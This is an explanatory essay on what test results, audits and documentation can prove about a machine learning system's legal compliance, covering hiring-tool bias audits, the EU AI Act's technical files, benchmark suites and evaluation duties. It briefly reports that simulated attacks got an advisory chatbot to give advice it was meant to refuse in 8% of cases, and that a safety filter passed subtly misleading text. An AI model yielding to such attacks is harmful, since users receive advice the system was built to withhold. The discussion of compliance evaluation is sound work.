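# What evidence should count as demonstrating legal compliance for a machine learning system

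## What a developer must prove, and to whom

Laws on discrimination, data protection and product safety apply to machine learning systems, which sort job applications, score borrowers and process personal data. Developers increasingly answer legal questions about these systems with test results, such as a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare systems), a ratio between the selection rates of two groups, or a list of failed attacks on a model. These results are all behavioural evidence, which comes from a system's outputs on chosen inputs rather than from its design, its data or the way its developer built it.

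Some vendors present a bias test as proof that their system complies with the law. According to pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment*, a summary for users of the firm's hiring tests, a yearly independent bias audit "ensures that our hiring tools are legally compliant". The audit follows New York City's Local Law 144, which bars employers from using automated hiring tools without a recent bias audit. BABL AI's *Harver Platform 2025 Bias Audit* (2025), the auditor's report for the same vendor, makes a much narrower claim. It addresses only the requirement for a bias audit, and leaves open whether the law covers the tool at all.

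### Five steps from a duty to a conclusion

The 0.93 is a selection-rate ratio: the share of one group that the tool selects, divided by the share of the group that it selects most. New York's rules call this an impact ratio, and PwC's *Independent Bias Audit* (2026), on the accounting firm's own hiring tool, defines it in the same way. If a model passes 400 of 1,000 men and 372 of 1,000 women, the ratio is 0.372 divided by 0.400, or 0.93. pymetrics treats anything under 0.8 as a sign of potential bias, so 0.93 looks comfortable. To get from there to "complies with discrimination law", one has to accept five things:

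1. The developer has correctly identified what the law requires.
2. The selection-rate ratio is a fair measure of that requirement.
3. The test measured the ratio properly.
4. The result holds for applicants outside the test.
5. The system in the test is the system that employers now run.

Title VII of the US Civil Rights Act forbids both intentional discrimination and neutral practices that in fact fall more heavily on a protected group, as the Supreme Court's 2009 decision in *Ricci v. DeStefano* sets out. US lawyers call the second disparate impact, and EU law calls it indirect discrimination. A selection-rate ratio is relevant to disparate impact, but it is poor evidence about intentional discrimination, because a model can select men and women at equal rates and still mark down an individual woman because of her sex. Local Law 144 also limits its audits to sex, race and ethnicity, so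 a developer could publish good ratios for every required category without having checked how the model treats applicants over fifty.

Whether the ratio is a fair measure depends on its construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) divides the evidence for this into several kinds, including content validity and criterion validity. Content validity is the degree to which the test covers the whole property rather than only the part that is easy to count. Criterion validity is the degree to which its results agree with an outside measure of the same property. The missing age group is a failure of content validity, so calculating the ratio for women more precisely would not fix it.

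An audit can use a different score cutoff from the one employers use. BABL AI's *Bias Audit for New York City Local Law 144* (2026), on an AI interviewer from the vendor Eightfold, calculated its rates using the median score in the dataset as the cutoff. An employer with many applicants will set a much higher one. Suppose two groups of equal size have scores that follow bell curves of the same width, one slightly below the other, so that the ratio of their rates at the median is 0.93. With the same model and applicants, the ratio falls to about 0.83 if the employer interviews only the top 5% of all applicants. For the top 1%, it is about 0.78, which is below the threshold that pymetrics uses.

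The next step is to infer the true value from the sample. A confidence interval is a range around a measured value, computed by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. For 372 of 1,000 women against 400 of 1,000 men, the interval for the ratio of the women's rate to the men's runs from about 0.83 to 1.04. For 37 of 100 against 40 of 100, which is nearly the same ratio, it runs from about 0.65 to 1.31.

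The interval accounts only for random variation in sampling and assumes that the sample is sound. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions that together allow a test score to be used as an estimate of performance on new cases. The developer must not have used the test data to build the model, the data must be independent draws from the same population as the new cases, and there must be enough of them. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. The conditions can be hard to meet in practice. For example, the race and ethnicity figures in the Eightfold audit rest on synthetic data, so they describe real applicants only to the extent that the synthetic data resemble those applicants, which requires separate evidence.

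Developers update models and employers change settings, so earlier test results may not apply to the version in use. *Making AI Compliance Evidence Machine-Readable* (2026) describes a partial remedy. The software that trains or runs the model stores its test results with hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change when the file changes. An auditor can then check which version each result belongs to.

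A developer may have good evidence for each step of a compliance argument and still not have demonstrated compliance. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) argues that separately justified inferences do not automatically form a justified chain. The conclusion of one study has to supply the premise of the next, so the two must match in the system examined, the population, the conditions, the outcome and the period. For example, a developer might have a sound audit of its hiring model's scores and a sound study showing that recruiters catch unfair rejections. If the recruiters in the study worked with a different product, the two findings support no joint conclusion, even if both reports refer to "the hiring model".

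### Burden and standard of proof

How much these gaps matter in law depends on who has to close them. The burden of proof determines which side loses if a matter stays unproved. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* (2019) divides it into a burden of production, the duty to bring enough evidence for a court to consider the point, and a burden of persuasion, the duty to convince the court. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be before a decision-maker treats a claim as established. Most civil cases use the balance of probabilities, commonly read as "more likely than not", while criminal courts in English-speaking countries require proof beyond reasonable doubt. Ross, in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof*, treats the choice of standard as a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For a hiring model, those are clearing a system that breaks the law and condemning one that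 does not.

Article 5(2) of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires the controller (whoever decides why and how to process personal data) to comply and to be able to demonstrate compliance. The controller must be able to demonstrate this to the national supervisory authority at any time. According to the Hellenic Data Protection Authority's *The accountability principle*, the duty applies even without a prior inquiry from the authority, and it shifts the burden of proof from authorities to controllers. In practice, this means controllers must document what they do and the choices they make, according to the *Accountability* page of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings the national authorities together.

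The EU's AI Act imposes its duty earlier, before sale, and places it on the provider, the firm that develops a system or has it developed and markets it under its own name. Hiring models fall into the Act's high-risk class. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, their providers must show that they meet the Act's requirements through a procedure called a conformity assessment, which they carry out by internal control, without an outside assessor. The provider therefore assesses its own compliance first, but under Article 16 of the Act a national authority can later require it to demonstrate that compliance. A July 2026 amendment moved the start of these duties for hiring systems to 2 December 2027 (National Law Review, 2026).

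A rejected applicant brings a discrimination claim in court after the decision, and the burden of proof shifts between the parties. In the EU, the applicant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the employer must then prove that there was none (Ringelheim, 2019, *The Burden of Proof in Anti-discrimination Proceedings*). In the United States, once the applicant has shown a disparate impact, the employer must demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. The defendant is typically the employer that used the tool, so the developer's bias test reaches the court as part of the employer's defence.

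The effect of inconclusive evidence therefore depends on who bears the burden of proof. Suppose nobody can tell from the evidence whether a hiring model has memorised the CVs in its training data. If the controller has told the data protection authority that the model contains no personal data, it must prove this, and its claim fails. Now suppose nobody can tell whether the model disadvantages older applicants. An applicant who sues for age discrimination has then not raised the presumption of discrimination, so the employer wins without having shown that the model is fair.

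### Compliance, due care and breach

People can easily misreport that employer's victory as proof that the model is lawful, because they tend to confuse three claims. Proof of compliance shows that a system meets the legal requirement. Proof of due care shows that the developer tested sensibly, wrote down what it found and fixed what it could. Proof of breach shows that the system, or the firm that used it, failed to meet the requirement.

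Under disparate-impact law, a developer's care does not establish that its model complies. HR-Guide's *EEO* page on the subject cites the Supreme Court's 1971 decision in *Griggs v. Duke Power* for the principle that good intent does not excuse a discriminatory procedure. A model may break the law despite an exemplary testing programme, or comply by luck even though its developer was careless. Care can still matter a great deal to a regulator setting a fine or a court hearing a negligence claim.

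Some laws make taking care the duty, and the pymetrics sentence is wrong about this kind of law. According to BABL AI, Local Law 144 requires that the audit assess disparate impact, that an independent auditor carry it out no more than a year before the tool is used, and that the employer publish a summary. BABL AI lists no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool had a ratio of 0.5 could meet all of these requirements and still give a rejected applicant initial evidence for a Title VII claim.

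A failure to prove breach is weak evidence of compliance. Ross makes this point about criminal courts, where a finding of "not guilty" means only that the evidence was too weak to justify blame and punishment for the act in question. The same is largely true when a regulator closes an inquiry or a test finds no breach. A hundred failed attempts to extract personal data from a model show only that those attempts failed. One successful attempt, if it yields a real person's record, can refute a claim that the model contains no personal data. Selection rates are less conclusive in both directions. A ratio of 0.7 raises the question of breach but doesn't settle it, because the employer can still prove that the practice is job related.

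### Evidence other than test results

Behavioural tests are popular partly because they take little time and money. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, recommends automated benchmarks especially to organisations short of time, expertise or resources, but acknowledges that they "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". An inspector could ask for far more than test results. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) proposes a collection of complete "snapshots" of AI systems, each containing the system's training and evaluation data, weights (the numbers that training produces), code, documentation and logs.

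Design documents record a system's purpose, its inputs and why its developer chose them. They can settle whether a hiring model receives an applicant's sex as an input, which a few hundred test runs might leave in doubt. But they are poor evidence of how well a system works. Vendors advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations (confident false statements) based on the tools' design, but Reynolds cites a later evaluation that found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries.

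Data records show where the training data came from and on what terms. Some legal questions depend only on that history. For example, a model's outputs cannot show whether its developer had a legal basis for collecting the CVs it was trained on. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) tells authorities to consider whether a firm that deploys another company's model has appropriately checked that the developer did not build it by processing personal data unlawfully. That check should cover, among other things, the source of the data. Attack tests are relevant to a claim that a model is anonymous, but the opinion also lists as useful evidence the steps the developer took to limit the personal data it collected.

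Process audits examine how the developer works, such as who approves a release and what happens after a failed test. They are the natural evidence of due care, but they are only indirect evidence of compliance unless the law requires the developer to follow a process.

A formal proof shows mathematically that a system has some property for every input in a defined class, including inputs nobody has tried. The best-known example in data protection is differential privacy, a property of certain training methods that provably limits how much any one person's record can change the probability of producing a particular model. For the property it covers, such a proof is stronger than any test. Someone must still argue that the limit meets the legal meaning of anonymity. A similar proof about a hiring model would need a formula for "job related", and there is no accepted one.

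Outcomes in use are records of what happened to real people, such as who got an interview, who got the job and how they performed in it. This is the most direct evidence for discrimination law, since a disparate-impact claim concerns a practice's actual effect. It comes too late for an assessment before sale. The employer usually holds it, while the developer holds the weights and the training data, and according to Reynolds, no single party observes the whole chain.

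## Test files for high-risk systems under the EU AI Act

Suppose a company wants to sell a tool in the EU that scores job applicants and gives recruiters a shortlist. Under the AI Act, the company must test the tool, put the results in a technical file and judge from that file whether the tool meets the Act's requirements. The Act regulates these steps in some detail but sets no pass mark for any of the tests, so the company has to decide what result is good enough, at least until a standard or a court sets a threshold.

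### From the test plan to the technical file

Article 9, on risk management, requires the provider to test the tool before selling it, to make sure that it performs consistently for its intended purpose and complies with the Act's other requirements for high-risk systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, the tests must use "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", so the provider has to choose its measure and threshold before it sees the results. Otherwise it could try twenty measures and report only the one on which the tool did best.

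The Act doesn't define "probabilistic threshold", but a natural reading is a threshold that allows for chance in the sample. For example, the provider might require the tool to shortlist more than 80% of qualified applicants, with the whole 95% confidence interval above that figure. If the test set contains 1,000 qualified applicants and the tool shortlists 860, the interval runs from about 84% to 88%, and the tool passes. If it shortlists 43 out of only 50, the rate is still 86%, but the tool fails because the interval runs from about 74% to 93%.

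This rule stops the provider from passing based on a small sample. But the provider chose the 80% threshold itself, and a competitor could write 60% into its test plan. Article 9 requires only that the threshold be appropriate to the tool's intended purpose.

Article 10 requires the provider to use training and testing data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and to examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination. Comparing the tool's selection rates is a separate check. If almost none of the CVs in the training data came from women over fifty, the provider has a problem under Article 10 even if the tool's scores look similar across groups.

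To check for ethnic bias, the provider usually needs to know people's ethnicity, which the GDPR treats as a special category of data and protects strictly. The AI Act makes an exception for bias checks. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, moved this exception from Article 10 to a new Article 4a and extended it to employers that use high-risk tools. Among other conditions, the provider must delete the data once it has corrected the bias. It may also use real data on ethnicity only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, won't do the job, even though real applicants' data are better evidence.

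Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness here means the tool keeps working despite errors, faults and inconsistent inputs. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the provider must also include the tool's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use.

"Accuracy" is broader in this law than in machine learning, where it usually means the share of correct predictions on a dataset. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues, 2026) quotes the Commission's request to the European standards bodies, which defines accuracy as the system's capability to perform the task its provider designed it for. For example, a hiring tool that agrees with past recruiters' decisions 95% of the time has high statistical accuracy, but it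 does its job badly if those recruiters made poor choices.

Annex IV requires the provider's technical file to describe the test procedures and test data, the metrics used for accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts, and why the performance metrics suit the system. The file must also include the test logs and test reports, dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider would have to argue for construct validity when explaining its choice of metrics, so an assessor who doubts that a hiring system's agreement with past recruiters measures anything useful should start with that explanation.

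The provider may not hold all the evidence it needs. If the hiring tool runs on another firm's language model, the provider and that firm must agree in writing on what information and technical access the provider will get. The makers of general-purpose models also have separate duties. Smaller companies may fill in a simplified form instead of the full file.

The file can also be used outside product safety law. Under the amended Article 77, national bodies that enforce the right to non-discrimination can obtain it through the market surveillance authority (the national regulator for products on sale) when they need it for their work. An equality body investigating a rejected applicant's complaint could therefore read the tests the provider ran before sale.

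### Who assesses the file

Nobody outside the company has to review the file for a hiring tool before the tool goes on sale. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the steps. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with the Act, examines its own technical documentation against the requirements, and checks that its development process matches the documentation, but it doesn't have to ask anyone to repeat a test.

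For other systems, the main alternative is assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to do this.

| System | Who assesses it before sale | Duties start |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit scoring and other uses in points 2 to 8 of Annex III | The provider alone | 2 December 2027 |
| Biometric systems whose provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider alone or a notified body, as the provider chooses | 2 December 2027 |
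| Other high-risk biometric systems | A notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products such as toys and medical devices (Annex I, Section A) | Whoever the law on that product requires | 2 August 2028 |

Common specifications are rules the Commission can adopt where standards are missing. For the last row, some product laws let a manufacturer avoid outside assessment by following harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all of the Act's technical requirements.

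A notified body can test a system as well as review its documents. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it starts with the provider's quality management system and technical documentation. Under point 4.4 of the annex, it can also demand further tests, and it must carry out adequate tests itself if the provider's don't satisfy it. An outside assessor may therefore rerun the evaluation of a face recognition system, but will not do so for a hiring tool. The Commission can extend outside assessment to hiring and the other uses in the first row, and must consider how well self-assessment has worked when deciding whether to do so, according to its page on Article 43.

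Some hiring tools on sale in 2028 may have no test file under the Act. As amended, Article 111 exempts systems that were on the market before the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. According to a recital to Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, one lawfully sold unit is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model, as long as the design stays the same. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030.

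### Who decides what is good enough

The *Article 15* page from Fraunhofer FOKUS, a German research institute, divides the evidence for accuracy and robustness into two groups. An assessor can answer some questions with yes or no, such as whether the provider has documented the tool's error rates and completed a robustness test, but a provider with a mediocre tool can earn a yes on all of them. Other questions require judgement about the context, such as whether the accuracy thresholds suit the tool's intended use.

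The provider makes this judgement first, but the Act's drafters expected standards bodies to take over much of it. In EU product law, the legislator usually sets broad requirements, and technical committees at CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards organisations, turn them into detailed specifications. If the EU's Official Journal cites such a specification as a harmonised standard, Article 40 gives a provider that follows it a presumption of conformity, which means the authorities accept that the tool meets the requirements the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise.

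The presumption moves the burden of proof. Without a standard, the provider of the hiring tool has to justify its 80% from scratch if a national authority asks. If the provider could show that it had followed a cited standard on accuracy, the authority would have to establish that the tool still fell short. Following a standard remains voluntary. For biometric systems, full use of harmonised standards also lets the provider do without a notified body.

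Following a standard creates a presumption of conformity only with the requirements that the standard covers. EN 18286:2026 covers quality management, meaning how a provider organises its design, testing and record-keeping. A company that follows it fully therefore gains no presumption that its hiring tool is accurate enough. The standards bodies have drafted separate standards for risk management (prEN 18228) and accuracy (prEN 18229-2). A standard can create a presumption only once it is finished and cited in the Official Journal.

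CEN and CENELEC planned to publish the standards in 2025, but by the time Frohnapfel and colleagues wrote, the expected date had moved to the second half of 2026. The high-risk duties for hiring tools were due to start on 2 August 2026 but were moved to December 2027. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 gives the reason as delays in standards, guidance and setting up national authorities.

Even a finished standard may not set a pass threshold. Frohnapfel and colleagues point out that a standard has to allow comparison between systems and still fit very different uses, and that fundamental rights usually call for a case-by-case weighing of interests. A standard could instead describe how the provider should choose and justify a threshold. The provider would then gain the presumption of conformity by following that method, even though it chose the threshold itself.

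The Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods under Article 15, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page. Article 96 also requires it to issue guidelines on applying the high-risk requirements. The July 2026 amendment set no deadline for these guidelines, but it set a deadline of 1 August 2027 for guidelines on combining the Act's duties with those under product law. Such guidelines can influence a court but do not bind it.

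A court will interpret "appropriate" only when someone brings a dispute, for example when a provider challenges an authority's order to take a tool off the market. For hiring tools, no dispute over these duties can arise before December 2027, so until then a provider that claims to have met Article 15 is relying on its own interpretation of the word.

### Turning the articles into checks

Several research groups have tried to make the requirements concrete without waiting for the standards. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) divides the Act into eleven broad requirements and lists ways to verify each one. It labels every method as either a control, such as a procedure or a record, or a test of how the system behaves, and notes whether the method applies to the data, the model, the provider's processes or the final product.

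The labels give a rough idea of how much behavioural evidence can show. For robustness and accuracy, five of the seven methods are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks. For human oversight, all seven are controls, such as confirming that a person can take over from the system at any time, so a benchmark score would not count towards the oversight requirement on this list. The list doesn't supply the missing numbers either. One of its accuracy checks is to review whether the model's confidence scores are "appropriately aligned" with its performance, so the assessor must still decide what counts as appropriate.

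Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, go further and write 43 criteria that software can check automatically, some before the developer releases a new version and others while the system is running. Each criterion passes or fails. Some only check that something exists, such as the summary of training data that the maker of an underlying model must publish. Where the Act uses an open term like "appropriate", the criterion needs a number. For robustness, they calculate the required pass rate as follows:

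threshold = max(floor, baseline − tolerance)

The baseline is the level the provider claimed in its technical documentation, and the tolerance is the largest drop from that level the provider has declared acceptable. The floor is a minimum set by an external source, such as a published benchmark or, one day, a harmonised standard. Suppose a provider claims that its system resists 92% of attacks, allows a drop of 3 points and uses a floor of 85%. The threshold is 89%. If the provider had claimed 80%, the threshold would be the 85% floor.

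So a provider can lower the threshold it must meet by claiming less, until it reaches the floor. Compliance therefore depends mostly on the floor, which no authority has yet set. Paul and Nandy acknowledge this. They want the provider to record each number with its source so that an assessor can dispute it, which is an improvement on leaving a threshold hidden in a script. They expect the numbers to change as standards and court decisions arrive.

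A provider can improve its chances of passing their bias check by sending fewer requests. The software sends the system the same request many times, changing only a detail such as the user's age or apparent gender, and measures eight features of the answers, including how strongly they recommend something and how much they hedge. The system passes if none of the eight differs between groups by a statistically significant amount, and a small test is less likely to detect a real difference. To stop providers from benefiting from small tests, a rule would have to fix the number of requests in advance or require the provider to show that any difference is smaller than a stated size.

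Paul and Nandy tried the criteria on two commercial systems. The first was a high-risk advisory chatbot that answered 12,000 questions a day. A team of lawyers and engineers had found eight problems in it by hand, and the software found the same eight in 18 hours of work instead of 72. People spent 14 of those 18 hours reviewing what it flagged. One problem was that the rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions had risen from 3.2% to 7.1% after the company updated the documents the chatbot drew on, and nobody had reassessed it. Of 200 attacks, 8% got the chatbot to give advice it was supposed to refuse.

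The second system wrote marketing copy and fell outside the high-risk class. Its safety filter blocked 99.2% of overtly harmful texts but let through 34% of subtly misleading ones. A provider free to choose its own metric could have reported only the first figure.

Two systems are a small sample, and the same misreading of the Act could have affected both the software and the human auditors. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the failures they report depend on their own interpretation of Articles 8 to 15. Their software does not cover the Act's organisational duties, such as quality management.

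*AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of how much lawyers' interpretations differ. The researchers had a language model write 120 excerpts from technical files for fictional high-risk systems, covering eight uses, including hiring, and five articles of the Act. They instructed the model to make about a third of the excerpts compliant and to build breaches into the rest. Six people with legal training then rated the excerpts from 1 (very unlikely to comply) to 5 (very likely), with three people rating each excerpt.

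The raters' agreement was 0.651 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions. Part of the disagreement came from two raters, one consistently strict and one consistently lenient, and without them the figure rises to 0.786. Disagreement was greatest on Articles 10 and 15, which rely on words like "appropriate". The three ratings for one credit scoring system under Article 9 were 1, 5 and 5.

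This is discouraging for an authority that wants consistent decisions, though the raters included law students and had no standards or case law to rely on. It also suggests that one lawyer's signed opinion is weak evidence that a file meets the Act.

Marino and colleagues also gave the excerpts to ten language models, all from 2025 or earlier and since surpassed. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the raters' median on 113 of the 120 excerpts. The weakest on the main measure of agreement, o3 mini, rated 54% of the excerpts as more compliant than the raters did and 2% as less compliant. A provider that checks its own file with a lenient model will tend to overestimate its compliance.

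The best model's agreement score of 0.863 isn't directly comparable to the humans' 0.651, because the model was compared with the median of three people, which smooths out their individual quirks, while the humans were compared with one another. More importantly, the excerpts describe systems that don't exist, so the benchmark only measures whether a model can find the flaws in a document. A provider's file could read well and still describe tests that the provider ran badly.

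### Individual decisions behind the average

The thresholds discussed so far apply to averages over a test set, which can hide a good deal of arbitrariness in the individual decisions that applicants care about. Suppose two hiring models each make the right decision for 90% of applicants but make their mistakes on different people. They then disagree about 20% of all applicants. The provider sells one of the two, perhaps because of a random setting during training, and that choice decides the outcome for one applicant in five.

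Researchers call this predictive multiplicity. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that it matters under the AI Act because Annex IV requires the file to include accuracy for "specific persons" as well as overall. They propose that providers train many models of similar accuracy and calculate a conflict ratio for each person, which is the share of models whose prediction differs from the majority's. If 120 of 200 models would shortlist an applicant and 80 would reject her, her conflict ratio is 0.4. The maximum is 0.5, an even split. They recommend that employers involve a person in deciding cases with high conflict ratios.

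They tested the idea on several datasets, including COMPAS, a US dataset on reoffending. With 500 models, about 48% of people received a different prediction from at least one model. An exhaustive search, which found over 2 million models of a simple type, raised this only to 52%, so a provider could get a fair estimate without much computation.

How much disagreement a test reveals between models depends on how the provider produces them. In an experiment with artificial data, half of the cases had outcomes that were equally likely either way. Training ten thousand models on identical data missed much of the resulting disagreement, while training 200 models on random resamples revealed most of it. A provider that wanted its tool to look decisive could retrain it many times on the same data and report that the models nearly always agreed.

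This argument is open to good objections. The full phrase in Annex IV is "specific persons or groups of persons", and a provider could reasonably argue that accuracy figures for women, older applicants and other groups satisfy it. Article 13, on the instructions for use, has the same phrase and requires the information only "when appropriate". Frohnapfel and colleagues themselves describe conflict ratios as one possible way to comply, and say that their advice to employers goes beyond what the Act currently requires.

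The 48% counts everyone for whom even one of the 500 models gave a different prediction, so it includes people whose outcome was hardly in doubt. The definition of "similar accuracy" can also be generous. In the main experiment on US employment data, the best model was right 77.6% of the time, and a model that was right 67.6% of the time still counted as comparable, though few employers would regard the two as interchangeable. With a narrower margin, fewer models would qualify, and the share of people with at least one differing prediction could only stay the same or fall.

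A low conflict ratio doesn't show that a decision is right, either. If the training data record years of recruiters passing over older applicants, all 200 models may learn to reject a well-qualified woman of 58, which would give her a conflict ratio of zero.

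## Benchmark suites for general-purpose models

Many hiring tools run on a general-purpose model, such as GPT-4 or Claude, which can do a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. Because such a model has no single intended purpose to test against, its provider usually runs it through a collection of benchmarks and reports a score on each. Several groups of researchers have asked what these scores can show about compliance with the AI Act.

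### From an article of the Act to a score

Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024), in *COMPL-AI Framework*, collected the requirements for high-risk systems and general-purpose models from the whole Act. They restated these as properties that machine learning researchers already study, such as robustness or absence of bias, and looked for benchmarks that measure each one. Each benchmark gives a score from 0 to 1, where 1 is best. They averaged the benchmark scores under each technical requirement, then the requirement scores under each of the Act's ethical principles, and finally the scores for the principles.

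The simplest example is Article 50(1), which requires providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI. Guldimann and colleagues turned this into a technical requirement called "disclosure of AI presence". To measure it, they had ChatGPT write 74 yes/no questions, such as whether the model can verify its "human status". The right answer is always no, and the score is the share of questions the model gets right. Claude 3 Opus scored 1.00, GPT-4 Turbo 0.97 and Yi-34B 0.36.

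The duty concerns the design of a whole system, while the test only covers what the model answers when someone asks. A company could probably build a compliant chatbot on Yi-34B by displaying a notice above every conversation, and a chatbot built on Claude 3 Opus could leave its users uninformed if they never asked. GPT-4 Turbo's two wrong answers are also hard to interpret, since Article 50 sets no acceptable error rate. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that they can't convert scores into conclusions about compliance until concrete standards exist.

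### Twelve models and their averages

The evaluation covered twelve models, all since superseded. Overall scores ranged from 0.72 to 0.84, with GPT-4 Turbo scoring highest. The models did well on avoiding toxic content (0.96 to 0.99) and much worse on fairness (0.37 to 0.63). Doing well on knowledge and coding didn't guarantee doing well elsewhere. Qwen1.5-72B had the second-best capability score of the nine open models but the lowest fairness score of all twelve.

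Every model scored 0 on traceability, which comes from the duty in Article 50(2) to mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. None had a built-in watermark, so Guldimann and colleagues conclude that none complied with this provision. GPT-4 Turbo still scored 0.84 overall. Guldimann and colleagues weight the requirements equally because the Act doesn't rank them, but a provider has to meet all of its duties, so very low toxicity doesn't excuse a missing watermark.

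The models' ranking can also depend on how their scores are averaged. Yi-34B scores higher than Mixtral-8x7B (0.75 to 0.74) when the average is taken over the five scored principles, but lower (0.68 to 0.69) when it is taken over the eleven technical requirements.

Some of the individual scores are also hard to interpret. In one fairness test, the model guesses whether people earn more or less than a certain amount, and its guesses and errors are compared for men and women. A model that guessed "less" for everybody would score a perfect 1.00, because it would treat both sexes identically. Mistral-7B scored 1.00 on this test and 0.02 on the other fairness test, which checks whether a model gives similar recommendations to people with different protected characteristics. COMPL-AI reports the average, 0.51.

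For several provisions, Guldimann and colleagues had no useful measurement at all:

| Requirement | Source in the Act | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining the system's output | Article 13 | No adequate tool exists for language models |
| Corrigibility (how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome) | Article 7 | It has no clear technical definition and depends on the rest of the system |
| Suitable training data | Article 10 | The researchers had no access to the models' training data |
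| Respect for copyright | Article 53 | The test covers only a sample of books, and every model scored at least 0.98 |
| Protection of personal data | Article 2(7) | The test looks for particular people's email addresses, and every model scored 1.00 |

They also found no technical requirement for the model in the principle of human oversight. Another problem with the copyright test is that the provider's duty, according to the European Commission's *Article 53* page, is to have a policy for complying with copyright law. The fact that a model never reproduces a book doesn't prove that its provider has such a policy. The near-perfect copyright and privacy scores still count towards GPT-4 Turbo's average over the technical requirements, which would fall from 0.81 to 0.76 without them.

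Guldimann and colleagues found that no popular model met even the Act's non-technical requirements, mainly because developers had disclosed too little about training and training data. This is the paper's broadest conclusion about compliance, and it doesn't rest on the benchmarks. It is also weaker than it sounds, because Article 53 requires providers to give their technical documentation to the authorities on request, not to publish it. The researchers accept that providers might be able to show a regulator better compliance.

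ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI's *COMPL-AI* page describes a second version of the suite, still in progress, with harder benchmarks and planned coverage of the EU's Code of Practice. Its current list of tests includes none for copyright, personal data or watermarks. The developers warn against comparing scores between versions, even on the same benchmark, because some tests now grade a model's written answer, whereas the first version used the probabilities the model assigned to each option. A provider that quotes a COMPL-AI score therefore needs to say which version produced it.

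### Evaluation duties for models with systemic risk

The Act sets further duties for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly the most capable models, whose effects on health, safety, fundamental rights or society could spread widely. According to the *Article 55* page of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from AI, providers must evaluate these models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which includes attacking the models and documenting the results. Article 55 sets no minimum score, so a provider that tests properly and records alarming results has met the duty to evaluate, although it must then deal with the risks.

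A provider can demonstrate compliance by following a harmonised standard, which brings a presumption of conformity. Until one exists, it can rely on an approved code of practice or show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, and following it is not "conclusive evidence of compliance".

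The Code gives simple benchmarks a limited role. Providers that sign it commit to running "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, throughout a model's life. These evaluations don't have to meet the standards of rigour in the Code's Appendix 3, but those in the full risk assessment that providers must complete before release do. A provider can therefore use a benchmark score to decide when to look more closely. It then judges whether the risk is acceptable, using criteria that it wrote and justified itself.

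In *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, Vanschoren (2025) quotes the criteria for rigour from the Code's third draft. A result is internally valid if it is accurate in the test setting, externally valid if it carries over to real-world contexts, and reproducible if the same inputs and conditions give consistent results. A safety framework hosted by METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, is annotated against the Code's measures and includes the same three criteria. Paskov, Berglund and Smith (2024) had proposed all three, along with portability, when no quality standards for such evaluations existed.

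COMPL-AI's 74-question test is fairly reproducible, since anyone can put the questions to the same model again. Its external validity is more doubtful, because someone who opens a conversation by asking whether the chatbot is human is in a very different position from someone who has confided in it every evening for a month.

According to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), Appendix 3.2 of the Code also requires providers to use at least state-of-the-art methods to bring out what a model can do, and to match the resources of people who might misuse it. This can mean giving the model tools, more computing time or extra training. This extra effort can make a large difference to the result. For example, if a model completes a dangerous task on 20% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, someone who tries five times will succeed at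 least once with probability 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%, while a benchmark that allows one attempt per question would report 20%.

Providers must usually bring in outside evaluators too. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), these evaluators must be qualified, independent and given adequate access, for example to the model's internal activations and to a version with the fewest safety measures. A provider can do without them if it can't find any after reasonable efforts, or if its model is comparably safe to one that has already been shown to be safe enough. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* states that this comparison depends partly on benchmark scores. If so, a benchmark result can directly relieve a provider of the obligation to use outside evaluators, so it matters which risks the benchmark covers.

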